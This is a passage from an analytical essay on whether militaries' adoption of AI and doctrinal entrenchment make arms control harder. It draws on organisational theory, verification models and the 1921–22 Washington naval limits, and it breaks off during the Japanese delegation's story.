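# Military adoption of AI and doctrinal entrenchment as obstacles to arms control

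## What the claim is and what it would take to test it

Arms control is agreement between states, by treaty or tacit understanding, to limit weapons and other military capabilities. Many who work on it believe that states will give up a weapon more readily before their armed forces come to rely on it than afterwards. Whether they are right matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because armed forces are already buying and using it while governments still disagree about what rules, if any, should apply.

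Campaigners made this argument in November 2026, shortly before a conference in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement urging states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Carolyn Horn of Amnesty wanted negotiations to open "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a similar appeal, warning that safeguards become harder to establish the longer states wait (Anews, *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late*, 2026). The conference ended with a pledge to develop rules within two years but no decision on whether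 they would be legally binding, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The appeal is at least ten years old. Sauer (2016) argued in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that "now" was the time for a ban. A ban may have remained possible for longer than he thought, or it may already be too late. To find out, we need a more precise claim than the slogan, and some defined terms.

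### The vocabulary

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, and his former colleague Megan Lamberth have written two of the fuller treatments of arms control for AI. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out that agreements can restrict a weapon at any stage of its life. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies early, by limiting access to the underlying technology. The treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions don't restrict the underlying technology, but they ban developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped each side's strategic nuclear arms. Other agreements restrict only how weapons are used in war.

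Restraint takes three main forms. A ban forbids possession, a numerical limit caps quantity, and a limit on use specifies how or against whom a force may use a weapon. These categories are not perfectly distinct. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to *employ* lasers designed to blind people permanently, so it is strictly a limit on use, but Lamberth and Scharre, like most writers, call it a ban.

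Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the type of verification they provide for: independent inspection, self-reporting, consultation, or none. Nearly 40% provide for none. Even without such provisions, states watch one another with satellites and spies, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on such methods for their first limits on strategic arms.

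Doctrine is the official account of how a force intends to fight, which the force teaches and uses as the basis for its training and plans. Procurement is the buying of equipment, from the first statement of a need to delivery and upkeep. Force structure is the units, posts and equipment that make up an armed force. In the United States, a new capability may begin as an experiment or pilot and later become a program of record, with its own approved budget line and office. A program of record has officials whose job is to request more funding, whereas a pilot can lapse when its money runs out.

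Integration is the extent to which a force has acquired a capability, fielded it and built it into operations, plans, training and supply. A capability is entrenched when integration has made it hard to remove, regardless of its military value. Most of the argument depends on this distinction between being hard to remove and being militarily useful.

### What military AI covers

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine because it is an enabling technology that improves many other things and has many civilian uses. Much of its military use does not involve firing weapons. They expected many applications to be in predicting when equipment will need repair, processing images and similar data work. These uses can still affect combat, because a force that maintains its aircraft better and reads its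 intelligence faster can move and decide sooner.

Systems that advise commanders and pick out targets are closer to the fighting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) surveys public evidence from 2019 to 2024. Among tools for command, targeting and report synthesis, it lists the US Project Maven and Israel's Lavender as deployed, and the Chinese armed forces' ChatBIT as only demonstrated. With such tools, a person may still give the order to strike, but software has helped decide what that person looks at.

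The Russian Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that seeks out a target and crashes into it. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine, and it reportedly has some AI-based autonomous targeting. Weapons of this type are hard to classify because the same one may need human authorisation on one mission and act by itself on the next.

Autonomy does not require AI. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* traces it to the "Rains Patent", a sheet-iron landmine that Confederate forces used in the American Civil War and that exploded under a soldier's weight. The definition the United States has given the UN covers systems that identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. Critics object that this would include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a criterion based on behaviour instead.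 Under it, a system needs special oversight if it cannot function without machine learning and the learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises. Many governments instead call for human control, meaning that people keep judgment over the use of force, but they define it in different ways.

Lamberth and Scharre remark that a limit of "no AI" would be about as workable as "no industrialization" would have been in the nineteenth century. States at that time regulated particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and submarines, with mixed results. Entrenchment may also vary by use. An armed force might depend heavily on AI for sorting intelligence and hardly at all on autonomous weapons, in which case its dependence on AI for intelligence need not prevent a treaty on autonomous weapons.

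### Three versions of the claim

The most cautious version of the claim is that *bans* become harder once armed forces have integrated a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre write that it "may" be easier, "in some cases", to ban weapons that armed forces have not yet integrated and do not rely on for defence. In the earlier paper they add that a weapon already in service may have advocates inside the bureaucracy. Their examples of successful bans in advance include blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Even this version would matter a good deal if true, because they also find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances. If integration ruled out a ban, states would have only limits on use, which have the poorer wartime record.

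Wan and colleagues go further. They describe a window for action that closes once armed forces have built autonomous weapons so deeply into their doctrine that "no state can afford to constrain them", which implies that *any limit* becomes harder, including ceilings and rules of use. Such a window may well exist, but their evidence does not test for it directly. They sorted treaties by oversight, not by how deeply armed forces had built the weapons into their doctrine, and a collection of treaties leaves out the occasions when states refused to sign one.

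The widest version of the claim covers any cooperation on AI. States whose forces depend on AI might become unwilling to share safety standards or information about accidents, even in civilian matters, for fear of helping a rival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason to expect something like this. It argues that economic and military motives have converged in AI, so commercial rivalry would drive development even if governments settled their military competition, and military rivalry would drive it even if firms agreed to slow down. But this mechanism would operate before any army had adopted AI. The paper also contrasts AI with chemical weapons, which it treats as a purely military matter. That contrast is too sharp, because chemistry was a civilian industry too, and states still regulated some of its military products.

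Recent American policy does not by itself show that entrenchment obstructs arms control. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, draws a clear contrast between an expert commission's recommendations of September 2025, including that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike, and President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy and a January 2026 Pentagon memo on accelerating AI. But a government can want to dominate a technology long before its forces depend on it, and that ambition would discourage cooperation even without entrenchment.

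### The opposite expectation

There are also good reasons to expect that deployment sometimes helps arms control. One is that it reveals a weapon's harms and failures. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. They also expect inflated beliefs about AI to become more realistic as armed forces field it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of targeting software that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A commander who has seen such a failure in the field may be more willing to accept limits than one who has only seen a demonstration.

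Deployment also gives states something to trade. A government that gives up a weapon its rival does not have gets little in return. Scharre and Lamberth hold that reciprocity, the fear that the enemy will respond in kind, keeps states to their agreements, above all in war. A state has little reason to fear such a response from an enemy that lacks the weapon.

Finally, rules are easier to write for a weapon that already exists. The 1907 Hague Convention prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities from the air, but its drafters did not foresee how little any city could do against bombers, so the distinction proved of little use. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that detailed rules are possible for weapons already in service, as with cluster munitions, but that bans made in advance work better when they address a weapon's purpose, as the protocol on blinding lasers does, rather than its technical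 features.

Neil Renic, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, takes a position in between. For a seminar at Oxford University, he distinguished regulation before a weapon has seen battle, regulation while it is new and not yet widely used, and regulation after wide and sustained use. In a blog post on autonomous weapons, he favours acting in advance but places the best opportunity at "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version soon. If he is right, the chances of restraint rise while the danger is becoming believable and fall later, perhaps when armies have reorganised around the weapon.

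The two expectations can both be true, because deployment could make numerical limits easier to negotiate and bans harder. Having something to trade helps negotiators agree on a ceiling, which lets each side keep part of what it has. Under a ban, each side would have to give up all of it.

### What would count as evidence

The main difficulty in testing this claim is that useful weapons are both widely deployed and hard to limit. Suppose a state buys ten thousand drones, rewrites its doctrine around them and then refuses to discuss a treaty. Entrenchment would explain the refusal, but so would the drones' effectiveness. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that opposition at the Geneva talks came from states already developing and using semi-autonomous weapons, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposing binding rules. Both explanations predict this. Scharre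 and Lamberth regard military value as the most important influence on whether states want restraint, but the legal scholar Sean Watts, whose criteria they summarise, lists wide deployment as a source of resistance separate from effectiveness.

The early history of bombing shows that states may oppose a ban on a weapon because they expect it to be useful, even before their militaries have built doctrine around it. In 1899 a number of states agreed to prohibit dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy, all of which had made progress in aeronautics, opposed a renewal. No one bombed an enemy from an aeroplane until 1911, so there was hardly a doctrine or a force structure to protect. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is similarly hard to attribute to a lack of entrenchment alone. No army had integrated the weapons, but no army gave up much either, since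 the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

Better evidence comes from cases where a weapon's usefulness does not match how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces. The strongest evidence would be a weapon that has lost much of its usefulness but that its own service still defends because of the cost of retraining crews, cancelling contracts or abolishing posts. Officials' private arguments are better evidence here than their public statements, since few delegates will tell a conference that they are protecting a budget.

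To test the version about bans, one would compare weapons of similar value that forces had integrated to different depths. A state that scrapped a weapon central to its plans would be evidence against this version, though weaker evidence if a substitute was ready. The version about any limit is easier to refute. A single ceiling or rule of use that cut into fielded forces and lasted would disprove it as a general law, though not as a tendency. A ceiling above what either side meant to build would not count, because it would constrain neither. Testing the version about cooperation requires comparing the same state before and after adoption, on subjects other than weapons. The comparison must allow for ordinary hostility between rivals, which would produce many of the same refusals.

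The difficulty of verification can also be mistaken for an effect of deployment. A bomb with AI may look just like one without it, and Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could update its software after inspectors leave. A government that refuses a limit because compliance is hard to verify would probably have refused it before deployment too.

Five historical cases cover weapons that armed forces had integrated to different degrees: the battleships and submarines of 1921 to 1945, chemical and biological weapons, missiles with several warheads, intermediate-range and battlefield nuclear weapons, and landmines and cluster munitions. Four current cases concern AI: the Maven system in the US armed forces and the removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from use there; drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine; AI in China's armed forces and the US-Chinese talks on human control; and the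 CCW negotiations on autonomous weapons.

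## Why armed forces resist giving up capabilities they have built in

If entrenchment is an obstacle in its own right, a defence ministry must have reasons to refuse limits on a weapon even after it has become mediocre. Scholars have found some of these reasons in how armed services work, and others in the practicalities of changing equipment and admitting inspectors.

### Services and their missions

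In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that governments act through large organisations, which mostly do what they have rehearsed, and through bargaining among officials, whose opinions depend heavily on the posts they hold. He opposed treating a government as one person who weighs costs and benefits. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, used the term "essence" for the view that the dominant group in an armed service holds of its proper missions and the capabilities they need. Officers tend to defend this essence, and the budget and independence that go with it, much harder than anything else. They also have careers to protect. In an air force whose generals all rose by flying bombers, a treaty banning bombers would remove the established path to senior rank.

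Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, helps explain why officers also become attached to ways of fighting. An established doctrine reduces uncertainty because everyone knows what to train for and what to buy. Changing it creates a period when the old method is gone and the new one does not yet work, and a war might start during that period. Posen therefore expected doctrine to stagnate unless the force suffered a defeat or civilians, alarmed by a foreign threat, stepped in, usually with help from dissident officers who knew the technical details. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that dissidents could achieve much. In his cases, peacetime change came from respected senior officers who created a new path to promotion for younger ones.

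Kaufman's (1994) *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy* deals more directly with arms control than either book, because one of its two puzzles concerns a treaty. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leadership wanted to keep any war from becoming nuclear, but the armed forces held to a strategy that contradicted this aim. Yet the same leadership got its way over the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Kaufman argues that civilians can force a change when they have a "policy handle", a way of redefining the question so that it no longer belongs to the military alone. Soviet civilians had a handle for missile defence but not for strategy. Negotiating with a foreign rival may itself help to create one, since diplomats and scientists can claim a say in a treaty but not in a war plan.

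An officer's post does not completely determine his opinions, as Kaufman admits. Marshal Moskalenko, who had served in the air defence forces, was more pessimistic about missile defence than Marshal Bagramyan, who ran the rear services and had no obvious stake in it. Inertia can also delay entrenchment. Officers who cling to established ways of fighting will be slow to rebuild them around AI or anything else new, so a force can buy a great deal of software before its doctrine depends on any of it.

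### What it costs to stop

Money already spent on a weapon is gone whether or not the state keeps the weapon, so a government that reasoned coldly would ignore it, though ministers who have to explain the waste to a parliament may find this difficult. The same government would still count switching costs, because they lie in the future. A force that gives up a capability has to retrain its crews, reorganise their units and buy a replacement, and the force can do less than before until the replacement works.

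*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) uses cluster munitions to show what replacing a weapon can involve. One cluster munition, which scatters many small explosives, covers an area that would otherwise take dozens of ordinary munitions. It also lets pilots attack anti-aircraft batteries without flying low over them. Without cluster munitions, an air force would have to fly more sorties and accept more risk for the same result. Buying a substitute and training people to use it is a switching cost, but the extra sorties would continue indefinitely, so avoiding them is part of the weapon's military value. Governments defending a weapon have little reason to separate the two, which makes entrenchment hard to measure.

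Skills decay as well. If an intelligence staff lets software sort its imagery for ten years, the analysts who could do the work by eye will retire, and nobody will have trained their successors. Going back then gets harder every year, even if the force buys nothing more. Allies can also make a capability harder to give up. Once one country's weapon is part of another's defence plans, giving it up means reworking those plans and perhaps offering the ally something in return. American governments, for instance, have cited the defence of South Korea as a reason to keep landmines.

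There is little direct evidence that switching costs sway governments. Watts observes that the United States, Russia and China, which have invested most heavily in landmines and cluster munitions, have been especially resistant to banning them. Switching costs could explain this, but these states also have very large armed forces and expect to fight large wars, so they would probably value the weapons more than most states do even if replacing them were free.

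### What inspectors would see

Verification gives armed forces a different reason to refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. The paper uses this problem to explain why two rivals so rarely negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce, though in principle they could do so and save the money. Fear of cheating does not explain this by itself, because a state that wants to prove its good faith can open its territory to inspectors.

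Their model has two states, one of which (B) might arm in secret while the other (A) watches. If B stays closed to inspectors, a deal can hold only if, with the notation slightly changed,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

Here k is what B spends on a round of secret arming, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that A's spies and satellites notice an attempt that has not succeeded. G is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, P is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most that A could offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is what B would gain by cheating. If τ is too low, B cheats and there is no deal. B can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but what they learn may also improve A's prospects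 in a war, perhaps enough that one side abandons the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this difficulty in three sets of rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its weaknesses. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

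Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) by asking which technologies make the problem worst. They use two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, based on its physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, and how cheaply it spreads. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, inspecting it will also reveal information about other things.

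Integration here means how widely armed forces use a technology, not how heavily they depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe code nuclear technology as low in integration because it serves a few purposes and is kept separate from other forces, although a nuclear power's whole strategy may depend on it.

They coded 24 technologies as high or low on each variable and divided some of them by period, which gave 29 cases. Five combined poor distinguishability with wide use: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. In this "dead zone" they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had serious verification problems. Long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970 had the opposite combination, and states limited both. In many of the other 22 cases, states reached some agreement by adapting how they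 checked compliance. States accepted close inspection of nuclear plants, which reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. For aircraft, warships and other conventional arms, they relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Space technology became harder to classify once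 spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. In June 1979 the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles but could not agree on satellites, so hostility between them cannot be the whole explanation.

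Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. This is an extrapolation, because their data exclude technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, and much military AI is of that kind. It is also doubtful that states ever much wanted to limit motor vehicles, and if they did not, the lack of a treaty on them is weak evidence about inspection. If the argument is right, though, wider military use of AI would make treaties harder to verify even if no officer minded giving it up. Some of the difficulty would come from civilian use, which armed forces do not control.

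### Acting early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can reverse at low cost if they turn out to be wrong.

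O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, holds that restrictions tend to be harder to obtain once a technology is in use, but concedes that regulating one still under development poses obvious problems. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) makes a similar point about technologies that have become cheap and widely available, and adds that states have seldom regulated a technology before it was widely adopted. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that states should act before anyone has shown that the weapons are militarily useful, a view that *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* reports and partly disputes. Before deployment, a government knows little about the harm a weapon will do or the advantage it will bring, and not knowing the advantage may make a ban easier to reach.

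The standard example of successful arms control is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It forbids states to use or transfer such lasers. By July 2024 it had 110 parties, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

Agreement still took a long time. Sweden proposed a ban during the original CCW negotiations, but other states rejected it. According to Watts, they disagreed about whether blinding by laser caused unnecessary suffering, and they feared that a ban might affect other military lasers, such as rangefinders and target markers. The United States resisted regulation until 1995, and its army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time of the conference. Many governments regarded blinding lasers as science fiction until early that year, when sellers advertised two types that could be used against people.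 The Pentagon then reversed its position and cancelled its research programme on blinding weapons. This sequence fits Renic's view that "viability" is the best moment to act.

American officials therefore had projects and budgets to defend, but no units or doctrine. Most of the systems in development seem to have been meant for use against optical sensors rather than eyes. Watts attributes the agreement partly to wording that did not restrict range-finding and target designation, which in effect exempted the lasers that armies already used. He also doubts that blinding lasers offered much military advantage, since they could hit only targets in the gunner's line of sight, which other weapons could also reach.

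### Deployment in the history of weapons law

Watts's larger aim is to explain why states accept rules on some weapons and refuse them on others. He proposes six criteria, of which effectiveness may be the most important. An effective weapon can reach enemies that few other weapons can, as flame weapons reach soldiers in fortifications, or it seems likely to win wars. Novelty has mixed effects. States accepted early rules on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them on submarines. Weapons whose wounds army surgeons can treat in the usual way tend to escape regulation. Disruptive weapons, such as the crossbow, also tend to escape it, even though the powers they threaten often try to ban them. Notoriety, which campaigners can build over years, makes regulation more likely.

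The sixth criterion is deployment, by which Watts means how far states have "acquired, fielded and integrated" a weapon into their operations. He finds widely deployed weapons "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof". Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions eventually produced bans, though not every major power accepted them. States have been somewhat more willing to accept rules on how they use deployed weapons. For example, governments that would not give up incendiary weapons agreed in 1980 not to drop them from the air on military targets within concentrations of civilians.

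Watts's examples of weapons that forces had not widely deployed when states agreed to regulate them include gas in 1899, biological weapons in 1925, and blinding lasers. These examples show what states were willing to sign, but the gas attacks of the First World War showed that states did not always act accordingly. Watts calls the link between non-deployment and tolerance of regulation "tenuous". States are unlikely to develop or deploy weapons that obviously violate the principles of the law of war, and that violation may also be what makes such weapons easy to ban.

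Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, covers much of the same history but asks only what makes a ban succeed. Scharre and Lamberth summarise her answer as eight factors. A ban is more likely to work if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, is ineffective, or does something that states can do by other means. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if earlier rules exist, if the public and campaigners care, and if enough states join, including those that matter most. The list does not include deployment, but it does include the availability of other means, which can make it easier for a force to give up a weapon it has already deployed.

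Scharre and Lamberth build on both accounts by separating whether a limit is desirable from whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and dangers to stability. A limit is more feasible if the line is clear, forces can stay behind it in practice, compliance can be verified, and few states need to agree. Like the earlier accounts, theirs does not treat deployment as a separate factor. Deployment could still matter indirectly, for example by making a force less able to comply once it has no other way of doing the job.

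### A worked example

As a simplified illustration, suppose that a state accepts a mutual limit if its gain from its rival's restraint (R) exceeds the sum of the military value it loses (V), its switching cost (S) and the risk of being cheated (C).

| Situation | R | V | S | C | V + S + C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a newly fielded weapon | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Accept |
| Ban after integration | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | Refuse |
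| Ban after integration, with a substitute | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | Accept |
| Rule on use after integration | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Accept |

The weapon is no more useful after integration than before, so integration alone makes the state refuse the ban. A substitute makes the ban acceptable again, even though removing the old weapon is no easier. The state gains less from the rule on use, because the rival keeps its weapon, and faces a higher risk of cheating in wartime. It can still accept the rule because it gives up so little, which may explain Watts's finding. If the rival has been building up the same weapon and R rises to 14, the state will accept a ban even after integration and without a substitute.

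Before deployment S is low, but nobody knows V. Suppose V is equally likely to be 1 or 9, while R is 10, S is 1 and C is 2. On average V is 5, so a ban is worth 10 − 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. A cautious general staff that assumes V is 9 will still refuse, because the ban's costs would then total 12, which is more than R.

Even a government that decides by average payoff may prefer to wait. If V turns out to be 1, it can accept a ban worth 6, and if V turns out to be 9, it can decline and get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 3 on average, compared with 2 for signing now. But this assumes that the offer stays open and that S stays at 1. If integration raises S to 5 while the government waits, a ban will be worth only 2 when V is low, so waiting is worth 1 on average and the government should have signed at once. Uncertainty can block an early agreement when governments overlook how much their own forces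 will adapt while they wait. The estimates of V are also not neutral, because the officers who advise on it are often the ones who would bear much of S.

### How much entrenchment explains

Watts and Crootof both regard effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states give up a weapon, and it may explain most of the resistance that seems to come from wide deployment. Chemical weapons help to separate the two influences because, according to Watts, they were widely deployed but never effective enough to decide a war. States eventually banned them altogether, which counts against a strong version of the entrenchment claim unless armies had integrated them only superficially.

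Services also sometimes want to get rid of a weapon. Halperin's theory predicts this, because work outside a service's essence takes money and people away from work inside it, and a treaty gives the service a respectable reason to stop. The number of weapons stockpiled or the amount spent on them may therefore be a poor guide to entrenchment. A large stockpile held by a neglected branch could be easier to give up than a small force whose commanders expect to run the service one day.

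Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, points out that treaties very often reflect decisions about force structure that states have already made. Before the naval limits of 1922, for example, tight budgets were already holding back shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan. Such treaties are therefore weak evidence that negotiators overcame entrenchment. Péczeli recommends beginning with capabilities that a state has already decided to do without, such as nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles in the United States.

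Péczeli also argues that arms control should not try to stop armed forces from integrating AI and other emerging technologies more deeply. The great powers already rely on these technologies to operate their forces, and inspectors could not practically count many of them. Instead, states should limit the most dangerous uses. They might promise not to launch cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems, or to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Many of these would be informal commitments, which governments can make quickly but also drop easily.

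If entrenchment mainly obstructs bans, this is sensible advice, because a guardrail can leave most of V and S untouched. But integration can make guardrails hard to keep too. A promise not to attack an enemy's nuclear command networks is easy to keep as long as those networks control only nuclear forces. If the enemy also uses them to command its conventional forces, commanders would have strong reasons to attack them in wartime.

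## Battleships and submarines, 1921 to 1945

Between the two world wars, the leading naval powers tried to limit two weapons they all had in service. At a conference in Washington in 1922, they capped their battleships, and the cap held for fourteen years. They also drew up rules there for submarine attacks on merchant ships, revised them in 1930 and 1936, and broke them soon after the Second World War began. Since the same governments negotiated both limits, the difference in outcome probably comes from the weapons or the kind of limit.

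### The battle fleet in 1921

Navies in 1921 compared their strength by counting capital ships, the big-gun armoured ships that included battleships and the faster battle cruisers. Many officers had learned from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval strategist, that a nation's standing depended on its battle fleet, and they planned for a decisive battle between such fleets. The United States was building sixteen capital ships under a 1916 programme meant to make its navy as strong as any other. Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had halted construction after the war. But its government reluctantly decided in the winter of 1920–21 to compete with both countries, according to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

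Japanese naval doctrine led officers to regard 70% of American naval strength as the least their country could survive with. Sadao Asada, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, explains that the navy's planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the US fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, just short of that margin. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large, and Japan should expect to lose. War games had reinforced this reasoning for years.

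Battleships were therefore about as entrenched as a weapon can be. Nearly every admiral also thought them decisive, so the case cannot show how much of the resistance to limits came from entrenchment alone, only whether governments could limit a weapon that was both entrenched and valued militarily.

### Hughes's proposal and the treaty

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by telling each navy which ships to give up. In the speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he offered to scrap fifteen American ships under construction, on which the United States had spent more than $330 million, and fifteen older ones. Britain would stop work on four new battle cruisers and scrap nineteen older ships. Japan would give up seven new ships and ten old ones, and cancel eight more that it had not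 started. None of the three would begin another capital ship for ten years.

| Navy | Ships to give up under Hughes's plan | Their tonnage | Ships kept under the treaty | Eventual ceiling in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 18 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 23 | 583,375 | 22, later 20 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 10 | 315,000 |
| France | none proposed | – | 10 | 175,000 |
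| Italy | none proposed | – | 10 | 175,000 |

An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times that day put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four new British battle cruisers, but the ship count does not.

The treaty that the five powers signed on 6 February 1922 followed this plan closely. Its text (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) names every capital ship that each navy could keep. It set ceilings in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A navy had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for war, for instance by removing its guns and ammunition, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Governments had to tell one another when they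 laid down and finished each replacement and how large it was, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship it was hurrying to finish, and gave up an older ship, the *Settsu*, instead. To balance this, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The entrenchment claim would predict this outcome, since the new ship closest to service was the hardest to give up. But the United States had a third battleship, the *Washington*, at much the same stage as the two it completed, and its navy sank that ship as a target in 1924. Maurer estimates that after one more year of work, seven other American ships would have been more than half finished, and he doubts that politicians would still have been willing to scrap them.

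### How governments overruled their admirals

The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the US Navy's civilian head, insisted that any agreement let the navy complete the 1916 programme. Hughes offered to scrap nearly all of it. His offer was so popular that the admirals at the conference could do little about it, Ernest May writes in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer. The public was tired of war, and Congress would not have supported a vigorous build-up, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). A US Navy history page gives money as the largest motive in all the victorious countries.

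President Harding, however, had campaigned for a large fleet and still wanted the six battle cruisers, so he was not simply imposing disarmament on his navy. Maurer shows that Harding and his advisers thought Britain or Japan might well refuse the offer, in which case Congress would have to support finishing the programme. Making the offer therefore did not force Harding to choose between the navy and its critics unless the other powers accepted it.

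In Britain, Admiral Beatty, the head of the navy, objected to the ten-year holiday. He wanted new ships that used the lessons of the war, and he feared that idle shipyards would lose the ability to build them. The second objection is entrenchment in the strict sense, because the industry needed orders to survive whether or not any particular ship was worth building. David Lloyd George's government was ready to accept the holiday without the navy's agreement because it feared that an arms race would harm an economy already burdened with war debts. Admiral Jellicoe had recommended keeping sixteen capital ships in the Pacific, in a fleet that would have cost £14 million a year to run.

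The Japanese government had the hardest task. The prime minister chose Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, as chief delegate because he thought no civilian could restrain the navy. Kato Tomosaburo had designed the eight-eight fleet, but in 1919 he admitted to a parliamentary committee that Japan could not keep up with the United States. He accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific, including American ones in the Philippines and Guam, which would make it harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, opposed this and telegraphed his dissent to Tokyo behind the minister's back. But the minister had already obtained the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the navy's greatest hero. Asada reports that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji shouted through tears, "As far as I am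 concerned, war with America starts now."

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the talks. Herbert Yardley, who ran their office, wrote in *The American Black Chamber* (1931) that one telegram authorised the Japanese delegates to fall back to 60%. Hughes could therefore hold out with little risk. The codebreaking may not have changed the result, though, because Asada finds that Kato Tomosaburo had concluded almost at once that Japan must accept.

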